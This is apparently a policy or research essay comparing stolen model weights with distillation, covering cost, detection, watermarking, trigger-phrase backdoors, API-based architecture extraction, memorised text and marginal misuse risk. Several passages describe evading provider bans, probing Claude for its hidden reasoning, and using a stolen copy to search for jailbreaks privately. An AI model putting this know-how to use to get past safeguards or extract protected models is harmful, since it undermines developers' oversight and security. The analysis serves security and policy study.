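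Earlier training can also make a model hard to redirect. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the plain version of Qwen2-7B learned a chosen behaviour almost perfectly, while a version previously fine-tuned away from that behaviour failed completely. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that even extra pretraining on ordinary web text can make a model do worse after fine-tuning. Larger models seem to stay flexible for longer, but according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), size only delays the loss. The difficulty can be overcome, as Cursor showed by turning a published version of Kimi into a very good specialist. A distiller who starts from a published model faces the same difficulty, unless its developer also published the version from before fine-tuning.

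Hardware is a more definite obstacle. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, which take up about half a terabyte when compressed to four bits each for running. Adam, the algorithm Cursor used for reinforcement learning, keeps two running averages for every weight. At the usual four bytes each, those averages alone would fill 8.3 terabytes. Training also has to store the weights at higher precision and the adjustments to them. In reinforcement learning, the model must also write all its attempts, some hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Cursor spread this work across chips in three regions and relied on Fireworks AI to run the model during training.

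Adapters need much less extra memory, because the algorithm keeps averages only for the few numbers it is training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that they perform about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, including a case where a 1.5-billion-parameter model became substantially better at reasoning for about nine dollars. A thief with enough chips to run a stolen model could therefore probably train it for a narrow purpose. Adding a large body of new knowledge, as Cursor did before its reinforcement learning, would be much harder with so few adjustable numbers.

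## What changes when the model runs unmetered and unobserved?

Further training a trillion-parameter model takes a lot of hardware, but many thieves would only want to use the model as it is. They could run it as often as their chips allowed, and nobody would charge them or read their requests. Someone who has distilled their own student model can do the same, so the thief's advantage has to come from not needing to collect the original model's outputs or from getting better answers.

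### What a provider controls

A company that sells access through an API charges for every token and limits how many requests an account can send. It can require proof of identity, keep logs, close accounts, block whole countries and retire a model that customers still want.

| Control | The thief | The distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Pays for chips and electricity instead | Pays for the answers, then for chips and electricity |
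| Rate limits | Free of them | Has to spread the collecting over many accounts |
| Identity checks | Free of them | Needs false or borrowed identities to collect |
| Logs | Leaves none of its use with the provider | Leaves a record of the collecting, but none of the student's later use |
| Bans | Cannot lose the model | Can lose accounts, but not the student |
| Regional blocks | Free of them | Needs proxies to collect from a blocked country |
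| Withdrawal of a model | Keeps the model | Keeps the student, but can collect nothing more |

The controls hinder a distiller only while it collects the model's outputs, and even then none of them works completely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, that offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. They fund the discount by using stolen credentials, substituting cheaper models and selling their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

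A buyer can get round Anthropic's prices and its ban on sales to China by using a reseller, without stealing any weights. But the reseller then replaces Anthropic as the observer, and the model it supplies may not be Claude. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a test by the German research centre CISPA in which a proxy's "Gemini-2.5" answered 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax runs a reseller through a shell company that sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to harvest the conversations.

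Bans don't last long either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave life-science researchers in blocked countries access to Claude, but the operators were back within days. The platform had sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that retains no data, which hid the content of the requests.

The same report describes a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude Sonnet 4 for work on bird flu and switched to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher could only use weak ones. Someone who has the weights of an old, lightly guarded model, stolen or distilled, can keep using it indefinitely.

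Paying customers don't always get the model they asked for, because Fable 5's classifiers can hand over to a weaker model, and can do so much more often on long technical jobs than in ordinary sessions. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of its model of that name, reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming projects. Moonshot sells a competing model, but it disclosed the figure as a reason its test might have underrated Fable.

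### Who gets noticed

Distillers have to send their requests to the company they are copying, which gives that company evidence against them. Anthropic matched the metadata on Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against MiniMax's published product plans. It noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The traffic also looks odd, because hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all concerning the same narrow skill. Distillers try to disguise this pattern. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

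Detection has hindered the distillers less than one might expect. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot in February, then counted far more exchanges from Moonshot between May and July than in the first campaign. A company can't recall answers it has already sent, or a student model trained on them, but it can act against future requests by tightening its safeguards, degrading the answers it sends, or taking the evidence to a government.

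A thief leaves different evidence, such as strange logins and unexplained traffic out of a data centre, and may hide it well. The published research has no good figure for how often thieves get away unnoticed. For their model of a theft over the network, Brown and colleagues assumed that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day. If that chance is p, a theft that takes T days stays hidden with probability

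(1 − p)ᵀ.

If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, a theft lasting 100 days would go unnoticed about 90% of the time. If it is 2% a day, which is no less plausible, the theft would go unnoticed only 13% of the time. The thief has to stay hidden only until the weights are copied, while a distiller has to keep sending requests until they have collected enough answers.

If the theft stays hidden, the developer has no reason to change anything. It may keep treating the model as secret, base release decisions on that belief, and leave the next model exposed to the same kind of theft.

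### Why Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude

Two of the distillers used Claude to answer their own customers. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed the users Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek's software looked for customers who were using its models through outside programming tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Opus.

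Moonshot and DeepSeek gave customers Claude's answers partly to gather training data, since both companies saved the conversations and extracted Claude's reasoning from them. But they could have gathered data without showing anyone Claude's answers, as Xiaomi did when it answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and replayed them to Claude afterwards. The simplest explanation of the difference is that Moonshot and DeepSeek thought Claude answered those requests better than their own models did, even though some of those models had already learned from Claude.

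Other motives are possible. A customer who sees Claude's answer responds to it, so the rest of the conversation makes better training data than a replay. The companies may also have been short of chips and forwarded requests they couldn't handle themselves. Anthropic doesn't date Moonshot's ten days. If they came before K3's release in mid-July, Moonshot had a weaker model to offer at the time.

The relays sent everything the customers typed to an American company, which stolen weights would have avoided. Anthropic describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese army, who loaded surveillance records of one person drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A request forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. If the two companies had held the weights of Opus, they could have given the same answers on their own machines. A distilled student would also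 have kept the requests private, but its answers would have been different.

Anthropic is the only source for the claims about the relays, though the Chinese authorities seem to have taken its account seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that the news came just before President Xi's visit to the United States and may have been a goodwill gesture. Either way, an investigation doesn't confirm the allegations.

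### The hardware for one private copy

A thief has to supply the computing that the provider would otherwise sell. To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Suppose a stolen model has 2 trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The weights then take up 2 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, at 288 gigabytes each, has

8 × 288 GB = 2,304 GB,

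or about 2.3 terabytes. The weights fit, with roughly 300 gigabytes to spare for the notes that the model keeps on every request in progress, which grow with the length of the conversation. That is enough to use the model but not to serve many people at once.

Developers of the best closed models don't publish their sizes, so the 2 trillion is a guess. Real figures are available for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips. K3's developer, Moonshot, stores most of them in half a byte each, which would make 1.4 terabytes, but it keeps some parts at higher precision. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. This leaves over 700 gigabytes free on the same server, more than the assumed model would, even though K3 has more parameters.

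Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips for K3 is meant for serving many users. OpenZeka, a technology company, has tested K3 on a single server with eight B300s, and Spheron has run its successor, the equally large Kimi K3.1 Pro, on one too. The model is also faster than its size suggests, because it is divided into experts and uses only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, for each token. The rest must still stay in memory because the next token may use them.

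SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that on programming-agent work, each chip processes 6,083 tokens a second when every user receives 50 a second. A server of eight chips would process about 48,700 tokens a second, or 4.2 billion a day. Nearly all of these are input, because an agent sends the whole history of its task with every request and the test counts it every time. In SemiAnalysis' earlier test, *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, B300 chips handled about seven requests at a time at the lowest cost listed. A server handling seven requests at 50 tokens a second each would write only 350 output tokens a second, or 30 million a day.

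That is the work of seven agents running around the clock, which could be plenty for a small team that wants privacy but is almost nothing for a company with customers.

### Is it cheaper than paying?

Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for input that its servers have recently processed and $15 for output. Suppose that output makes up 1% of an agent's tokens and new input 5%, and that the remaining 94% is repeated history. An average million tokens would then cost

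0.94 × $0.30 + 0.05 × $3 + 0.01 × $15 ≈ $0.58.

SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running K3 on B300s at $0.10 per million tokens, a sixth of that. But this is for a very large cloud company, which pays about $2.26 an hour for each chip it owns. A thief may have to rent, and AI Tech Connect's *NVIDIA B300 Maths* quotes rents of up to $9.16 an hour. Older chips are even less cost-effective, as SemiAnalysis found with Nvidia's H200. The table scales the measured costs to the $9.16 rent where it applies.

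| Way of using Kimi K3 | Cost per million tokens, input included |
|---|---|
| Large cloud company, own B300s, busy | $0.10 |
| Rented B300s at $9.16 an hour, equally busy | about $0.42 |
| Moonshot's API, with the mix assumed above | about $0.58 |
| Rented B300s, one request at a time | about $1.20 |
| Large cloud company, H200s, one request at a time | $4.85 |

A server rented at that rate costs $73 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, so it has to be about 70% busy before it becomes cheaper than the API. These figures are rough because they combine separate test rounds with a guessed mix of tokens and one of the higher rents on the market. Even so, a thief with a modest amount of work would probably save little or no money. A customer who cares only about price has an easier option in the grey market, where a tenth of the official price would be less than even the large cloud company's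 costs in this example.

A distiller has the same expenses but can choose how large a student to train. A thief has to run the stolen model at its original size or spend extra computing on distilling it into a smaller one. Being able to choose the size helps the distiller only if a smaller student is good enough, and Moonshot chose to make K3 very large.

### One copy and a service for millions

Serving the public favors different hardware from running one copy. A chip works most efficiently when it processes many requests together, because it then reads each weight from memory once for all of them. Providers therefore buy racks such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips closely enough to work as one machine. In the earlier SemiAnalysis tests, at the same speed per user, a rack system handled about 171 requests at a time for $0.036 per million tokens, while the B300s handled about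 seven for $0.14. In tests of the older Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis ran a rack with 2,048 to 4,096 simultaneous requests and found no comparable setting on single servers.

If each server handles seven requests at once, a million simultaneous requests would take more than 140,000 servers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a somewhat older Kimi model. One private server, at 350 tokens a second, would supply less than a millionth of even the low estimate. A thief can easily hide a single copy, but taking many customers from the original's owner would require enough chips to be noticed.

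Banerjee argues against stealing weights for profit, using the example of Russia, which lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI with OpenAI's own model. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers unusually good performance for its price, but expects that the developer would respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back. In a footnote, he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer down.

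The thief's copy also misses any improvements the developer makes after the theft. Anthropic's customers moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 within months, and K3 already has a successor that anyone can download. A thief can train the copy further, as Cursor did with Kimi, but needs another break-in to get the developer's next model. A distiller also has to collect outputs again for each new model, but can start as soon as it goes on sale if they have kept a supply of accounts.

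A distiller can operate in public more safely than a thief can. Moonshot sells access to K3 and gives away the weights, despite the accusations. Doing the same with stolen weights would be much riskier, because the owner might recognise them.

### Recognising a stolen model

If a suspicious model appeared on a public API, the developer would send it the trigger phrase that Banerjee suggests and see whether it gave the unlikely answer that the original model had learned. The phrase needs to be long and strange enough that no customer types it by accident.

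The test would also distinguish theft from distillation. A distiller doesn't know the phrase and would almost certainly never send it, so the answer would not be in the student's training data. A model that responded correctly would therefore very probably be a copy of the original. Banerjee expects that being exposed this way would hurt a state diplomatically.

Brown and colleagues tested a method that marks the weights themselves. They hid 128 bits, enough to record the time and the server a copy came from, in tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. If each served copy carried its own mark, a developer that found a stolen file could work out when and where someone had taken it. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. They could still read the whole message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether someone could remove the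 mark on purpose, and a serious thief might train on far more than 1.2 million tokens.

The owner can check for the mark in the weights only by getting hold of the file, for instance if the thief publishes it. Testing for a trigger phrase requires only access to the model's answers, but the owner won't have that if the thief keeps the copy private. A thief who wanted to sell access could also use the stolen model to train a new one and sell that. The new model would carry no mark in its weights and, unless the thief had come across the phrase by chance, no trigger. It would probably be somewhat worse than the original, like any other student.

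## What can be learned by studying the model's internals?

A thief can also study the stolen file, either to build better models or to attack its owner. Having the weights gives the thief white-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) defines as full access to a system's inner workings, including the ability to train it further. An API customer has black-box access and can only send inputs and read outputs. A distiller has white-box access to the student model but only black-box access to the teacher.

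### What the file exposes

The weights are a set of numerical tables. The number and shapes of these tables show how many layers the model has and how wide it is, meaning how many values represent each token between layers.

The thief can run the model on any text and record the activations, which are the values each layer passes on, and the attention patterns, which show how heavily the model draws on each earlier token. The thief can also compute gradients, which show how much a small change to any weight or any part of the input would alter the output.

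Researchers use activations to find features, internal patterns that represent a concept. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor can only collect examples of pandering, but with access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't distinguish the two, the model probably can't either, and so can't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

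Someone who has found a feature can strengthen or weaken it to steer the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites research that traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations. It also cites ROME and MEMIT, two methods that locate and edit individual facts in the weights.

Gradients help researchers trace an output to its causes. An API customer can only change the input and see how the output changes, and Casper and colleagues say this often misidentifies the cause. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

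The table adapts their list of audit techniques to the thief and the distiller.

| Analysis | What it requires | Distiller, on the teacher | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Queries | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | Token probabilities | Barely, since APIs show few or none | Yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Gradients | No | Yes |
| Finding and altering internal features | Activations and weights | No | Yes |
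| Further training to uncover hidden abilities | The power to change the weights | Only where the provider sells fine-tuning | Yes |
| Review of training data, code and methods | The developer's own records | No | No |

Anyone can do everything in the first five rows on a downloaded open-weight model. A thief therefore learns little that a downloader couldn't, except about the stolen model itself. A student model is a poor substitute for studying that model's internals, because two models can behave almost identically and still differ inside, as in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment.

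The thief also has limited tools for studying the model's internals. Researchers have worked out in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe doing so at scale as an open challenge.

### How much an API gives away

An outsider can recover a little of a closed model's design through its API. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

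z = W h.

Each set of scores may have 100,000 entries, but it is computed from only d numbers, where d is the model's width, so the scores can't vary freely. If the width were two and the vocabulary three, every possible set of scores would lie on one plane, and any two different sets could normally be combined to produce all the others. An attacker can therefore find d by collecting the scores for many prompts and counting how many sets are linearly independent. The count stops rising when it reaches d.

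In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models and found the width to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 and discovered that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial APIs did not return all the scores, but many returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used these two features to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. In *Logits of API-Protected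 LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately estimated the width at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000.

Even the recovered layer is not quite the original. For any invertible d × d table G,

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h),

so the same scores could come from a different last layer with different layers before it. The attacker gets W G without knowing G. The last layer is also a tiny part of the model. With a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would hold a billion weights, or 0.05% of a model with two trillion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

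Methods that recover an entire network work only on very small networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) illustrates its method on a network with about 1,150 parameters. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that most commercial providers now reveal at most the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let customers adjust scores. They also show that an attacker can still estimate a model's dimensions under these restrictions.

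To find the width, they sent odd prompts, such as strings of mixed symbols, that make the model's next token very unpredictable, and sampled each one until they had probabilities for the same large set of tokens under many prompts. To find the number of layers, they timed the model's replies. The time T that a model takes to read a long input of ℓ tokens is roughly

T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α,

where L is the number of layers, and the attacker estimates the constants α and β from open models of known size.

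On 32 open models, their estimate of the width was off by 23% on average. For models above three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even given an accurate width. The method used a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $1.2 million at the $3 per million that Moonshot charges for new input. The largest model they tried had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

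*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a cheaper way to estimate a model's size, by asking it 1,400 obscure factual questions. A model can't deduce the exact year in which some little-known organisation was founded, so it has to store the answer, and larger models can store more. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows that even an API that returns only tokens can leak information about the last layer through rounding errors, if customers can still adjust token scores.

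A competitor can thus learn roughly how large a closed model is without stealing it. The weights would give the exact dimensions and details these methods don't recover, such as the number of experts and their sizes. The competitor could copy that design in its next model. But the developers of strong open-weight models publish their designs, so copying the closed design would help only where it is better than the published ones.

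### Recovering memorised text

Models store some of their training text word for word, and a thief might hope to extract private code, licensed data or personal information. The best measurements come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, who tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

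p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they ran the same test on a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

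Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had used in training, but the rate varied enormously between books. The model had memorised nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced almost the entire text. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

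Memorisation increases with a model's size and with how often a text appears in the training data, according to the research reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The effect of repetition limits what a thief can recover, because the texts a model sees most often are usually those that anyone can find online. A private document that appeared once is much less likely to be memorised word for word, unless the developer trained on it repeatedly.

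The tester must also already have the text, so the test is better at confirming that a developer used a particular book than at recovering an unknown document. To find unknown documents, a thief would have to generate large amounts of text and guess which parts were real.

API customers can extract memorised text too. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* mentions research that circumvented commercial systems' safeguards and extracted training text. But a passage with a probability of 0.1% would appear only about once in a thousand attempts. With the weights, a thief who has a candidate text can compute its probability in a single pass, and no provider filters the output. A distilled student is of little use here, because it has memorised its own training data, which includes the teacher's training text only where the teacher reproduced it.

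### How much the weights reveal about how the model was made

Banerjee thinks stolen weights would reveal a model's architecture "but not much else". A reader replied that a thief might also work out some of the training data. The reader added that the architecture would be easy to read if the company had saved the model as a program object, but harder if it had saved only a list of numbers.

A model's weights can give a thief some information about its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to use the weights to select web text that resembles a model's fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the selected text sometimes performed nearly as well as the original. The thief gets a workable substitute for the fine-tuning data this way, though not necessarily the data itself.

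*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each subject area. The researchers blended the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions to imitate the missing stages in between, and inferred each area's share from these blends. At best, their estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points per area for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small, old models. A thief would need the weights from both before and after fine-tuning to try this.

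A thief who asks another AI to interpret the weights could easily be misled. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a language model may name the right dataset simply by guessing a popular public one, so a correct answer doesn't show that it interpreted the weights correctly.

Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could extract the company's research secrets by prompting it. The reader doubted that current frontier models were trained on such material. If one was, it might have learned the ideas without memorising the wording, and the thief could check a suspected training trick by trying it on a small model. The risk is probably greatest for models reserved for a developer's own staff, because developers have more reason to train these models on company code and documents.

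*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study co-written by Nevo, examines the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It sorts these insights by the stage at which developers use them. Unlike weights, the insights are scattered across code on researchers' computers, internal documents, conversations and people's memories. According to a footnote in the study, weights can reveal some of them.

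| Kind of insight | Examples | What the weights would show |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during pretraining | Model architecture, training algorithms, ways of selecting data | The architecture, and at most traces of the rest |
| After pretraining | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, efficient fine-tuning | The resulting behaviour, but not the tasks, the scoring or the order of steps |
| Running the finished model | Compression, routing between experts, software that wraps around the model | The experts and any compression of the file, but not the software |

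The weights also don't record the approaches the developer tried and dropped, so a rival with the finished model would still have to repeat the failed experiments to learn what doesn't work. Participants in RAND's workshop on insights discussed the value of that knowledge.

Some insights are easier to steal from people than to reconstruct from a model. The study notes that an important insight can be brief enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Its experts thought attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states, could feasibly obtain insights through human sources. Other insights are visible to any customer, such as the idea of training a model to reason at length before answering.

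Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's algorithmic secrets as well. A rival could therefore learn a great deal about model development from a break-in, even if it learned little from the weights themselves.

Distillers have received research help simply by asking for it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help with infrastructure, model design and the practice environments for reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes Claude as assisting with Alibaba's own projects, not leaking Anthropic's methods. This help may still be more useful to a developer than a table of layer sizes, because Claude can explain a design, adapt it to the customer's hardware and fix the code.

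A thief could get the same help in private from a stolen copy, and a distiller could get it from the student model, as far as the student's ability allows. So for a developer that wants to learn how to build models, the stolen weights are probably more useful as an assistant than as an object of study.

### Looking for weaknesses in the owner's products

The thief could also use the copy to attack the original, for example by finding prompts that get past its refusals. Someone who searches for weaknesses through an API exposes every attempt to the provider. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A thief could run such a search on the stolen copy without the provider seeing it, then use only the successful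 methods on the real product.

The search would also be more efficient, because gradients show which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. An API customer has to estimate the gradients from many queries or work by trial and error.

A weakness found in one model is useful against another only if the other model shares it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe the usual measure, transferability. If 100 inputs fool a substitute model and 40 of them also fool the target, transferability is 40%. They say transferability rises as the two models become more similar, though their study concerns image classifiers.

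Weaknesses carry over between language models as well. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacks developed on an open model. An attacker can therefore find some of a target's weaknesses by studying a model that is free to download. A student trained on the target's answers might reveal more, but it won't necessarily share the target's particular mistakes, while an exact copy should share nearly all of them. The size of a stolen copy's advantage over a student or a download is unknown because neither study measured it.

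The thief also has only part of the product. A prompt that defeats the refusals in a stolen copy of Fable would still have to get past Anthropic's classifiers, and it might stop working when Anthropic updates the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that black-box tests show how a system would behave in practice. An attacker who queries the real product tests the current model with all its filters.

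The weights should help most in finding weaknesses that appear only in rare circumstances. Casper and colleagues say that ordinary testing is unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. They also say that some hard-to-find failures are easier to uncover by manipulating the model's internal activations. The trigger phrase that Banerjee suggests developers plant in their models is a backdoor. A thief who planned to sell access to the copy would have good reason to look for the phrase and train it away first.

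## Do these differences matter for misuse?

Anyone can download a capable model and strip out its refusals, so stolen weights make misuse worse only to the extent that they help attackers more than what they could already use.

### Measuring the gain

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for measuring such a gain, developed for open-weight models. It defines marginal risk as how far published weights increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds no marginal risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. The framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing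 defences, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. Applying the framework themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune an open image model on a particular victim and run it on a laptop. The first judgement is now dated, since they made it in early 2024, when they knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model.

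In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risks from closed models, from other technology, and from weights that are already public. These conditions also apply to theft, with small changes. Stolen weights add to the danger only if the attacker can do more with them than with an API account, with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, with the best freely downloadable model, or with a distilled student, if the attacker has enough money and skill to make one.

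Developers have since used the method on their own releases. OpenAI, for example, compared its altered gpt-oss with rival open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well behind it. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and at Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond the risk from closed ones.

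Tse and colleagues warn, as Wallace and colleagues did earlier, that small increases in risk from one open release to the next can add up. These releases also reduce what a thief gains by stealing a closed model's weights. If open models caught up with the best closed ones, theft would add nothing to misuse, but only because every attacker could already download an equally dangerous model.

### How far behind the free models are

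The gain over downloading an open model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high on an index run by Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, matched Claude Fable 5.1, while the newer Fable 5.2 scored well above both. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

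Other estimates of the lag between open and closed models are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the two by the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, compares Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, with earlier closed models.

| What the estimate measures | Source and date (2026) | Lag |
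|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | Raschka, December | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model | Raschka, December | 177 days |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla, September | about 4.4 months |
| General ability, average since January | Epoch AI, May | 4 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July | 4 to 7 months |

These figures count only models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and CAISI found larger gaps in its unpublished tests than developers' own figures showed. Three months is therefore a fair, though perhaps low, estimate of the lag for ordinary work at the end of 2026, and six or seven months is a fair estimate for hacking. A lag of twelve months is also plausible, since Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 of six to twelve months.

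### What models have done for attackers so far

A lead on benchmarks matters for misuse only if better models make real people more dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in biology, run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods.

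Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no models (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps, but was not significantly more likely to complete any task. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model. So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. On the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of models runs from about a quarter of the success rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

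Models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. On three of the four sets with expert results, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

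Hands-on skill may not be the whole explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial today might have a different result. But the new analysis tested only the advice, not whether novices would succeed with better advice.

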